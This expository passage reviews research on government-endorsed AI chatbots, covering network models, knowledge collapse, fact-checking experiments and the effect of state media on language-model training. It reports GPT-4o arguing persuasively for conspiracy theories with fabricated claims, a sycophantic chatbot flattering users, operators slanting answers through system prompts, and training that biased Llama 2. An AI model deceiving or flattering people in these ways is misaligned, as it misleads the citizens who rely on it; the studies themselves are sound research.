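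Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. He compared three networks: a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours; a wheel, in which one member of the ring is also connected to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest when it succeeded. The wheel was in between on both accuracy and speed. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only nearby researchers, so someone elsewhere keeps testing.

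Zollman tested every possible network of up to six researchers and found that the proportion of possible links that existed best predicted failure. Inequality in the number of links had no correlation with failure. The harm came from everyone receiving the same results at once, so his results don't support blaming an official chatbot's central position in the network. A chatbot that passed every new finding to every researcher would have this effect whether a ministry or a company ran it.

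Unequal influence can cause harm in other models, where people only average one another's opinions and no new evidence arrives. According to Zollman's 2025 survey, groups of equally reliable people do best in those models when everyone has the same number of connections. If some people are more reliable, the group does best when those people have more connections. This is a reason to give a tax authority a large audience on tax questions.

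Later work has found that the Zollman effect holds under much narrower conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the benefits of fewer connections disappeared when the models' parameter values changed. Zollman accepts in his survey that diversity helps mainly on hard problems, where the options are nearly equal or the results very noisy. On easy problems people find the answer anyway, and restricting communication only slows them down. However, some experiments with people solving search puzzles have found that limiting information improved a group's performance. Taken together, these findings make the Zollman effect a poor reason to stop a government from sharing evidence widely.

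The effect can occur only when people learn about an option solely by trying it and stop trying whichever one looks worse. Choosing a method for teaching children to read meets these conditions, but looking up a filing date does not. If early trials of the better reading method are unlucky and an official system then recommends the other one to every school, no school will produce the results that would expose the mistake. Government endorsement makes this more likely if schools follow official advice more uniformly than they follow one another, and requiring schools to use the system makes it more likely still. But a government can also pay some schools to keep testing the alternative. Individual schools have too little reason to do so on their own, since they risk using a worse method while other schools also benefit from what they learn.

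### What employers lose by sharing a ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that uniformity can cause a loss even without learning over time. They consider two employers who choose in turn from the same candidates. Each can use a human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those made by the other employer's evaluator, or a more accurate algorithm, whose mistakes they would share if both used it. They prove that, under certain conditions, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators.

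A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. There is one good candidate and two poor ones. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. Both methods order the poor candidates at random, and a coin toss decides who picks first.

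| Rival uses | Chance of hiring the good candidate with a human evaluator | Chance with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A human evaluator | 41.25% | 47.5% |
| The algorithm | 38% | 40% |

Each employer therefore chooses the algorithm. When both use it, they hire the top two candidates on the same list, and one of them gets the good candidate 80 per cent of the time. With two independent evaluators, this would happen 82.5 per cent of the time, because the second evaluator often spots the good candidate when the first has missed them.

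Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem depends on scarcity, since a candidate hired by one employer is no longer available to the other. Any number of people can know the income tax threshold, so the theorem is not an argument against a shared source of such facts. It applies more naturally when a chatbot steers people towards something scarce, such as school places. Checkers' time is also scarce, and if fifty journalists ask the same system which government claims look doubtful, they may all investigate the same three and leave the rest unchecked.

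Employers acting in their own interest produce this uniformity even without a government's endorsement. A government would remove any remaining variety if it required every public body to use one system, but would preserve some if it bought from several suppliers.

### AI systems that learn from the people they inform

The models so far treat the shared source as fixed, but chatbots may also learn from text written by people they have already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of a quantity and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of their acquaintances. An AI system averages everyone's current estimates, giving some people more weight than others, and feeds the result back to them. The paper measures how far the final consensus lies from the ideal outcome,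 which is the plain average of all the starting estimates.

People listen mostly to their own group, so the larger group's information already counts for too much. An AI system that updates quickly picks up this distortion, returns it to the public, and then learns from the beliefs it has just shaped. The paper proves that if the system updates faster than a certain speed, almost no choice of weights reliably improves on having no AI, while some choices do if it updates more slowly. To count as reliable, the same weights must help at every level of reliance on the AI and across a range of social segregation. If the majority is four times the size of the minority, the range in the proof extends to societies where links within a group are more than 80 times as likely as links between groups. The paper notes that these bounds are sufficient for the proof but not necessary for the result.

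Giving extra weight to the minority does not reliably help. When people rely little on the AI, the extra weight helps in a moderately segregated society, but it overcorrects in a well-mixed one and also does harm in a highly segregated one.

The same paper compares one AI system for all subjects with separate systems that each learn from the people who know a subject at first hand. The separate systems leave the public better informed on every subject than having no AI system would. Replacing them with a single system leaves the public worse informed on at least one subject. The theorem covers only a single system that keeps each group's weight the same across subjects. It would not apply to a government portal such as America.gov if the portal's chatbot retrieved tax answers from the tax authority and health answers from the health department.

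Retrieval from official pages also weakens the feedback, because the answers do not come directly from public opinion. The feedback could return if officials drafted those pages with AI tools. AI systems trained on their own output can lose accuracy and rare content, which computer scientists call model collapse. Baumann and Akçay (2026) argue in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* that the harm depends on how severe this collapse is and how strong a reason people have to do the work without AI. Peterson (2025) adds in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that the output of language models tends towards the centre of their training data, so heavy reliance on them could narrow public understanding. An official chatbot would be most at risk of losing details such as a rare exception to a benefit rule. Endorsement would strengthen the feedback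 by increasing reliance, but a government that knows which of its pages people wrote and checked could exclude the rest from retrieval.

### The knowledge-collapse model

People may also stop producing the knowledge that a chatbot and its checkers depend on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a good decision as requiring both general knowledge, such as how the benefits system works, and knowledge of one's own case. It assumes that knowledge of one's own case is useless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn about their own case also add a little to the general stock. They consider only their own case when deciding how much effort to make, since the general knowledge mostly benefits others.

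In the model, AI gives people accurate advice about their own cases. They sensibly make less effort, which reduces what they add to the general stock. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. If X is the stock of general knowledge (strictly, the precision of the public's estimate), next period's stock X′ follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

Here e is each person's effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Effort rises with X because general knowledge makes it more worthwhile to study one's own case. Effort falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate.

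The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its payoff falls by 1 per cent. When little general knowledge remains, the effort needed to maintain the stock of it, X, is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). The stock therefore recovers if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking if ε is above 4. For example, if the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the previous effort. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to half, which is enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little to stop the decline.

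When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge slides towards having none. If the AI's advice is accurate enough, this happens however much knowledge the society starts with. Below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate advice still leaves a smaller stock of general knowledge. Under a further technical assumption, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls, whether the elasticity is above or below 4. Popular accounts that present collapse as inevitable ignore the elasticity condition.

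In the model, AI that helps people pool general knowledge, represented by a larger I, always raises welfare. A chatbot that helps people find and understand the published rules is closer to this kind of pooling than to personal advice, while one that tells a claimant which box to tick substitutes for her own effort. Many official systems will do both. In that case, very accurate personal advice still erodes general knowledge in the model, unless pooling improves quickly enough as the AI gets better.

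The model does not include shared errors, meaning false statements that everyone believes. Its public information is noisy but right on average, and nobody steers it. The model is relevant to error correction because people who read the rules to settle their own claims may notice that an official page is wrong, and they stop reading the page if a chatbot settles their claims for them.

### Objections to the collapse model

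Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the trap depends. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and add that the elasticity probably varies a great deal between fields. Doctors and lawyers may keep learning even when AI answers well, because they have licences and liability to worry about, while people filling in a form once have no such reason.

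The best evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions to where researchers can't see them, or spent the time they saved on harder problems. The decline doesn't establish that the elasticity is above 4 or that general knowledge is shrinking.

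Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures, and can make it easier for people to write up what they learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar partly anticipate this with a version of their model in which AI generates some general knowledge without human effort, as it can in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. This version holds AI's contribution fixed, so the objection is strongest if AI adds more general knowledge as it improves. However, little of the information an official chatbot needs can be generated without human effort. Long waits at a benefits office, for example, come to light because claimants and staff report them.

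Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out people who maintain knowledge whether or not it helps with their own decisions. Her example is grandmothers, who pass on decades of experience to younger relatives. A proposition in the original paper implies that a steady contribution from such people would remove the zero-knowledge trap. This is a good objection to the paper's most dramatic result, but the same proposition implies that more accurate AI advice would still reduce the stock of knowledge.

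The remedy proposed in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* is harder to defend than the paper's diagnosis. In its model, the best policy for a society at risk of knowledge collapse is to withhold AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently cap the accuracy of that advice if it would otherwise be too accurate. A government that applied this policy to an official chatbot would be deliberately giving claimants worse advice about their benefits. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that companies would degrade their products or that governments could agree to make them. They would rather improve how people pool their knowledge, which the model also favours. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, blames markets that reward prediction more than verification, and wants public institutions that make claims open to audit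 and challenge.

The collapse mechanism works the same way with a commercial chatbot as with a government-endorsed one, but endorsement could make it stronger if people trust official advice enough to stop reading the rules. A government also employs or funds many of the people Robbins has in mind, including statisticians, librarians and benefits advisers. If it cut those jobs because its chatbot could answer the public's questions, it would lose people who work on general knowledge whether or not they need the answers themselves.

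## Experiments on how people respond to AI and government fact-checks

Researchers cannot tell from the models how much a government's name increases deference. Their experiments have mostly measured how people respond to AI systems in general. One experiment in Singapore tested this more directly by putting a government's name on the answer.

### A government's name on a fact-check

In *Fact Checking Chatbot*, Lim (2024) showed 527 Singapore residents 16 news headlines in screenshots of a WhatsApp chatbot. Below each headline, the chatbot said whether it was true or false and credited the verdict to Gov.sg (a government website), The Straits Times, or an "Artificial Intelligence fact checking system", or gave no source. Participants then rated how authentic the news was. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong, which helped to separate people who followed the verdict from people who already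 knew the answer. Afterwards, participants said how much they trusted each kind of fact-checker.

| Source of the verdict | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Judgements that matched the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 58% |
| News outlet | 5.01 | 61% |
| AI system | 4.51 | 68% |
| No source named | – | 61% |

Participants followed the government's fact-check labels least, although they trusted the government most. The paper's abstract also claims that people with high trust in the government followed its labels less. The published results do not establish this, because they are averages for the whole sample and are not broken down by trust. Participants who trusted the government may well have followed its labels more than those who distrusted it.

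Lim suggests that people discounted the government's verdicts because it was checking claims about itself. The headlines came from the government's own fact-checking site, and many concerned its conduct, such as a false report that it had proposed a population of 10 million. Someone can trust a government in general and still doubt its word on a question like that. People may have thought an AI system had no stake in the answer. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require headlines about sport or science as well. The government's name also had only a small effect: people followed verdicts with no name on them just 3 percentage points more often than verdicts with the government's name.

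These percentages can be used to estimate roughly how often people deferred. Because half the verdicts were wrong, someone who ignored them would still have matched about half. If everyone else adopted the verdict, people deferred in about 16 per cent of judgements under the government's label and 36 per cent under the AI label. The limit calculated earlier, 29 per cent for a public that is right 70 per cent of the time, lies between the two.

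Correct verdicts helped people most, and incorrect ones misled them most, when they were labeled as coming from AI. On a four-point accuracy scale, participants scored 3.02 with a correct AI verdict and 2.33 with an incorrect one, the widest gap for any source. Overall accuracy hardly differed between sources, but only because half the verdicts were wrong. If the fact-checker had usually been right, the readers who deferred to it most would have been the best informed.

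None of the participants saw a verdict from a government's own AI system. An official AI fact-checker such as Malaysia's is labeled as both AI and government, and the experiment does not show which label would matter more. The experiment also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the verdicts participants saw came without reasons.

### Labels on newer chatbots

More recent experiments have tested labels that disclose facts about a chatbot or warn people about it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with an AI disclosure and the EU's label for AI-generated content. Nearly all participants who saw the label remembered it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing the chatbot's effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

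Warnings had a similarly limited effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and belief in its objectivity, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared labels giving an answer's sources or the chatbot's confidence in it. The differences between labels were small and largely disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

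In these experiments, as in Singapore, people's stated views of a source did not reliably predict whether they followed it. A government seal may therefore change behaviour less than its supporters or critics expect. But most users already know that a chatbot is an AI system without a disclosure, whereas they learn from a government's name that somebody is officially responsible for the answer. Endorsement also brings more people to the system. Experiments that show everyone the same chatbot cannot measure that effect, which may be larger than any effect on trust.

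### Wrong and uncertain answers

An experiment with an early version of ChatGPT shows how a fact-checker's mistakes affect its readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw an assessment by ChatGPT 3.5, could click to see one, or saw a fact-check written by people. The researchers measured discernment, the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones.

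ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. It confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. People who had to see these assessments showed 4.5 percentage points less discernment than people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT had mostly failed to confirm.

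When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took phrases such as "It is possible that" as partial confirmation. The 9-point rise is based on just two headlines. People also became more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but also false ones that it was unsure about.

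The overall failure is now mainly of historical interest, because newer AI systems can search for recent news and confirm far more true stories. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tested fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on 1,592 Americans. The checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but these results don't suggest that readers have become better at spotting the remaining ones.

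An AI answer can also remove the doubt that would have led someone to look further. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

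In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could ask it. A replication found a drop from 44 to 3 per cent. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the rate of declining fell from 35 to 1 per cent. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time and people with it 9.2 per cent, so some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised it from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

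Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this at every question. People with access to AI then declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. They also asked for advice less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. Someone claiming a benefit has far more at stake and may be more careful still, but a voter who accepts a wrong answer about the government's record loses almost nothing personally.

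The advice was deliberately wrong, so the fall in accuracy does not estimate the harm a normal chatbot does. Answering more questions would have been sensible if the AI had usually been right. Nobody has established whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the system is reliable. The result matters most for questions that an official chatbot answers even though it cannot answer them well. For those questions, it would help if the chatbot admitted uncertainty, as long as its wording did not suggest that a doubtful claim is probably true.

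### Republicans and the fact-checker's identity

Many US Republicans consider professional fact-checkers biased, so they might accept a correction from an AI system more readily. For *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann recruited 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 and showed them a simulated Facebook feed. Its 17 posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of which were false. Each post had either no label or a fact-check credited to independent fact-checkers, other users or AI. Participants could react to, share or comment on the posts.

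The main analysis covered the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post. They engaged with 57.5 per cent of the false posts that had no label. An AI label reduced that share by 2.3 percentage points and a label from other users by 2.1. A label from independent fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0, which could be due to chance. The 1.3-point advantage of AI labels over fact-checker labels held in several further checks. Labels of any kind widened the gap between engagement with true and false posts by 2.9 points.

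These effects are small, with AI labels preventing about 23 reactions, shares or comments for every thousand times participants saw a false post. Engagement is an imperfect measure of belief, since people sometimes comment on a post to disagree with it. The experiment is better evidence that Republicans don't reject AI corrections than that such corrections greatly reduce misinformation.

*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann's own summary, suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than the alternatives. If so, attaching a government's name to an AI system could make its fact-checks less effective by tying the system to a party. The experiment by Renault and colleagues gives this worry some support. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.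 Grok's association with Elon Musk is a likely reason, although the experiment did not isolate its effect.

An official chatbot might divide people the same way, with the governing party's supporters deferring to it and its opponents turning to other sources. The opponents would keep checking the chatbot, which would help correct errors, but officials might find it easier to dismiss the mistakes opponents reported as partisan complaints.

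### Facts in conversations about conspiracy theories

A one-word verdict makes little use of a chatbot's ability to respond to a person's particular reasons. In experiments published in 2024, Costello and colleagues had people talk with an AI system that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, unusually large effects for this kind of research. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated whether people had responded to the evidence or merely deferred to the AI.

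In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their belief in it, on average at 82 out of 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
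| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the standard one. The other features may still have contributed modestly, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the whole effect.

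The second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and by 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated. Of the participants who initially thought their theory was more likely true than false, 23 per cent thought the opposite after the full conversation.

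Combining this experiment with the 2024 data, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) moved 10.7 points more than a comparison group, so deference explains only a limited part of the effect. This is good evidence for the reply to Mill that a chatbot can teach people the reasons for a belief, and it suggests that an official system could persuade some citizens who distrust it. It also implies that people could be just as persuasive as the chatbot if they had the relevant facts.

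People who respond to evidence can be misled when the evidence is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The AI argued either for the theory or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version was about as willing and as effective in both directions. When it promoted a theory, about 23 per cent of its checkable claims were clearly false, yet participants rated its arguments as stronger than those of the AI that argued against the theory.

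People in these conversations responded to what looked like evidence, and many could not tell when the AI had made it up. An operator who wanted to mislead the public could exploit this by editing the system prompt. But in the third experiment, an instruction in the system prompt to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief in conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

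A government that bought such a model would struggle to make it promote crude falsehoods. It could more easily get a flattering account of a minister's record, because an operator can build one from true statements by leaving out unfavorable ones. Some of the remaining 4.6-point rise probably came from such selection, since most of the AI's claims under the accuracy instruction were true.

Corrections worked well in these experiments. In the first experiment, participants misled by the AI without safeguards had a second conversation, in which they learned that it had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers knew whom they had misled and could correct them within minutes, unlike the operator of a chatbot that people use anonymously, such as America.gov.

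### Whether people look for a second source

Defenders of official chatbots can point out that citizens remain free to consult other sources. The best evidence on whether people use such a freedom comes from China, which blocks many foreign news sites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass the censorship and followed them for 18 months. A draft of the paper gives a sample of 1,800 students, while a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, gives about 1,400 (*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*).

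Nearly half the students with free access never used the tools. According to SCCEI, fewer than 5 per cent of those who received no encouragement used them to read foreign news. Other students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters introducing foreign sites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their average time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

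Reading foreign news taught the students more about events that domestic media censored, made them more pessimistic about China's economy and lowered their reported trust in the government by 21 per cent. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. They think fear of reprisal probably doesn't explain the initial lack of interest, because the students kept reading once they had started.

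Knowledge spread only modestly between students. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In a model Chen and Yang fitted to their results, this spread was too small to inform the student population even if many more students received free access. If every student also received the encouragement, enough would seek out the news for everyone to become informed.

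People may therefore not consult other sources even when the government leaves them legal. The Beijing result probably overstates the problem for countries with a free press, where people come across competing accounts without looking for them. But many of the students knew that their domestic media were censored, which gave them a reason to look elsewhere. People who use an official chatbot whose answers are fluent and usually correct may see no such reason.

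The experiment is also encouraging because a cheap, temporary prompt had lasting effects. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." An official chatbot could do this by showing an independent source beside its own answer.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, which suggests that a link can reassure readers who never open it. People who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, because sceptical people may be more likely to check.

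### Years of use and the people who check

Most of these experiments on AI lasted less than an hour, while citizens may rely on an official chatbot for years. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI system, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised their accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items without help fell by 15.3 points between the first and last sessions, almost entirely because they recognised fewer fakes.

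The study is weak evidence that AI erodes people's skills. It had no comparison group that judged the same items without ever using AI, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness or short-term dependence within a session may account for part of the result. The study does suggest that correcting people's beliefs does not by itself teach them to spot later errors.

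Experiments on individuals also cannot reproduce a system that is official for everyone. If a chatbot misleads a participant, people around her who got their facts elsewhere may correct her, which is less likely when everyone relies on the same chatbot. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare whole towns or agencies, because individuals within one town share the same information environment.

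The samples also consist of students and ordinary members of the public, but how long an official error lasts may depend more on a small number of journalists, benefits advisers and persistent claimants. A chatbot could do serious damage if it led most of these people to stop checking official information, even if it didn't change how well the average person tells true claims from false ones. A government that introduced its chatbot in some regions before others could look for this effect by comparing how many errors in official information people reported in each region and how long officials took to fix them.

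## How state media and state rules shape what language models say

In most of the experiments on individuals, researchers decided what the AI system would tell people. Governments influence the answers of commercial chatbots in two main ways, by shaping the text that language models learn from and by making rules about what the models may say. Influence through text can reach companies and users far outside a government's borders and requires no contact between the government and the company.

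### Scripted news in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. The researchers ran six studies, five of them on China, where government control of the press is traceable. China's Publicity Department writes articles for newspapers to print, and the researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles linked to these scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought using approved sources. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected.

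The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training set built from large-scale copies of the web. It counted two documents as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, and stayed close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

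Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where readers would have little reason to suspect that the text came from an official script. A company that removed those sites from its training text would therefore keep most of the state's wording. A match is not evidence that a document is false, though, since scripted reports can contain accurate facts, such as the date of a party congress.

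Commercial companies do not publish their training text, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. By the researchers' measure, the state media phrases were no more predictable than the others. The models' training data therefore probably included this text, but the test cannot show how much the text affects their answers about politics.

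### Extra training on Llama 2

In the third study, the researchers changed the training text themselves, so it is the only one of the six that can directly show that state media text changes a model's answers. They used Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that anyone can download and that was originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy further on scripted news, another on unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with the original model's answers.

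After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Unscripted state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered, "China is a democratic country." The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

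The experiment shows that training on state-scripted news can bias a model's answers, and does so more than training on other Chinese text, but it doesn't show how much the same news biases a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles last, and text used late in training tends to have more influence. A commercial model learns from these articles mixed in with far more other text.

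### The same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, so if state media had influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt, without knowing which was which. When the prompts were about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For prompts about other subjects the figure was 52.8 per cent, no different from guessing. When AI judges replaced the assistants, the figures for prompts about China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus.

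The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same tilt. The sixth extended it to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its official language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two sets of answers differed little, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

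These audits changed only the language of the question, so they establish that language affects the answer. The reason has to be inferred, and the link with press freedom across countries is a correlation. People writing in Chinese may write more favorably about China than people writing in English do, whether or not the state scripts what they write. Waight and colleagues checked some alternatives. The cross-country pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, and it persisted when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. They concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six. That is a fair reading, although most of the causal evidence comes from the experiment on Llama 2.

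The audits also record only which of two answers is more favourable, so a slight difference in tone counts as much as a flat contradiction. The English answer may be the less accurate one. But a citizen who asks about her own government gets an answer that depends on the language she asks in, with no indication that it does.

Waight and colleagues repeated the audits on newer models. Their companion page *Model Audit* reports that all the commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, still answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persisted. The new percentages are not strictly comparable with the old ones, because this time the researchers dropped every prompt that a model refused in either language. This removed more than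 a fifth of the prompts in the China audit for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small gap between languages because its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing answers between languages cannot reveal a slant that is the same in both.

These results weaken one safeguard against shared errors, the chance that rival chatbots will disagree. A Chinese speaker who asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about the Communist Party might find that they all leaned the same way, because their makers draw on much the same web. Asking again in English would be more revealing, but many people can't do that and few would think to.

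Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. They worry that governments now have a reason to seek it by publishing more freely available text in consistent wording. The same mechanism could also be useful. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, they found strong signs that public health bodies also influence models' answers, especially in languages that few other countries use. A health ministry could presumably improve every chatbot's answers to parents by publishing its schedule clearly, without running its own chatbot.

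### Independent outlets are leaving the web crawls

State media text matters more if independent reporting disappears from the rest of the training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* by extracting 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of public training sets. They released the resulting dataset in October 2026. Their definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose editorial line a government controls. In the English web crawls, government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

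That figure is a share of state media pages, not of all news or the whole web. State media of every kind made up 0.36 per cent of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6 per cent in 2017. Multiplying the shares shows that the main change over the whole period was the fall in independent public broadcasters, from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent of all English pages. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent.

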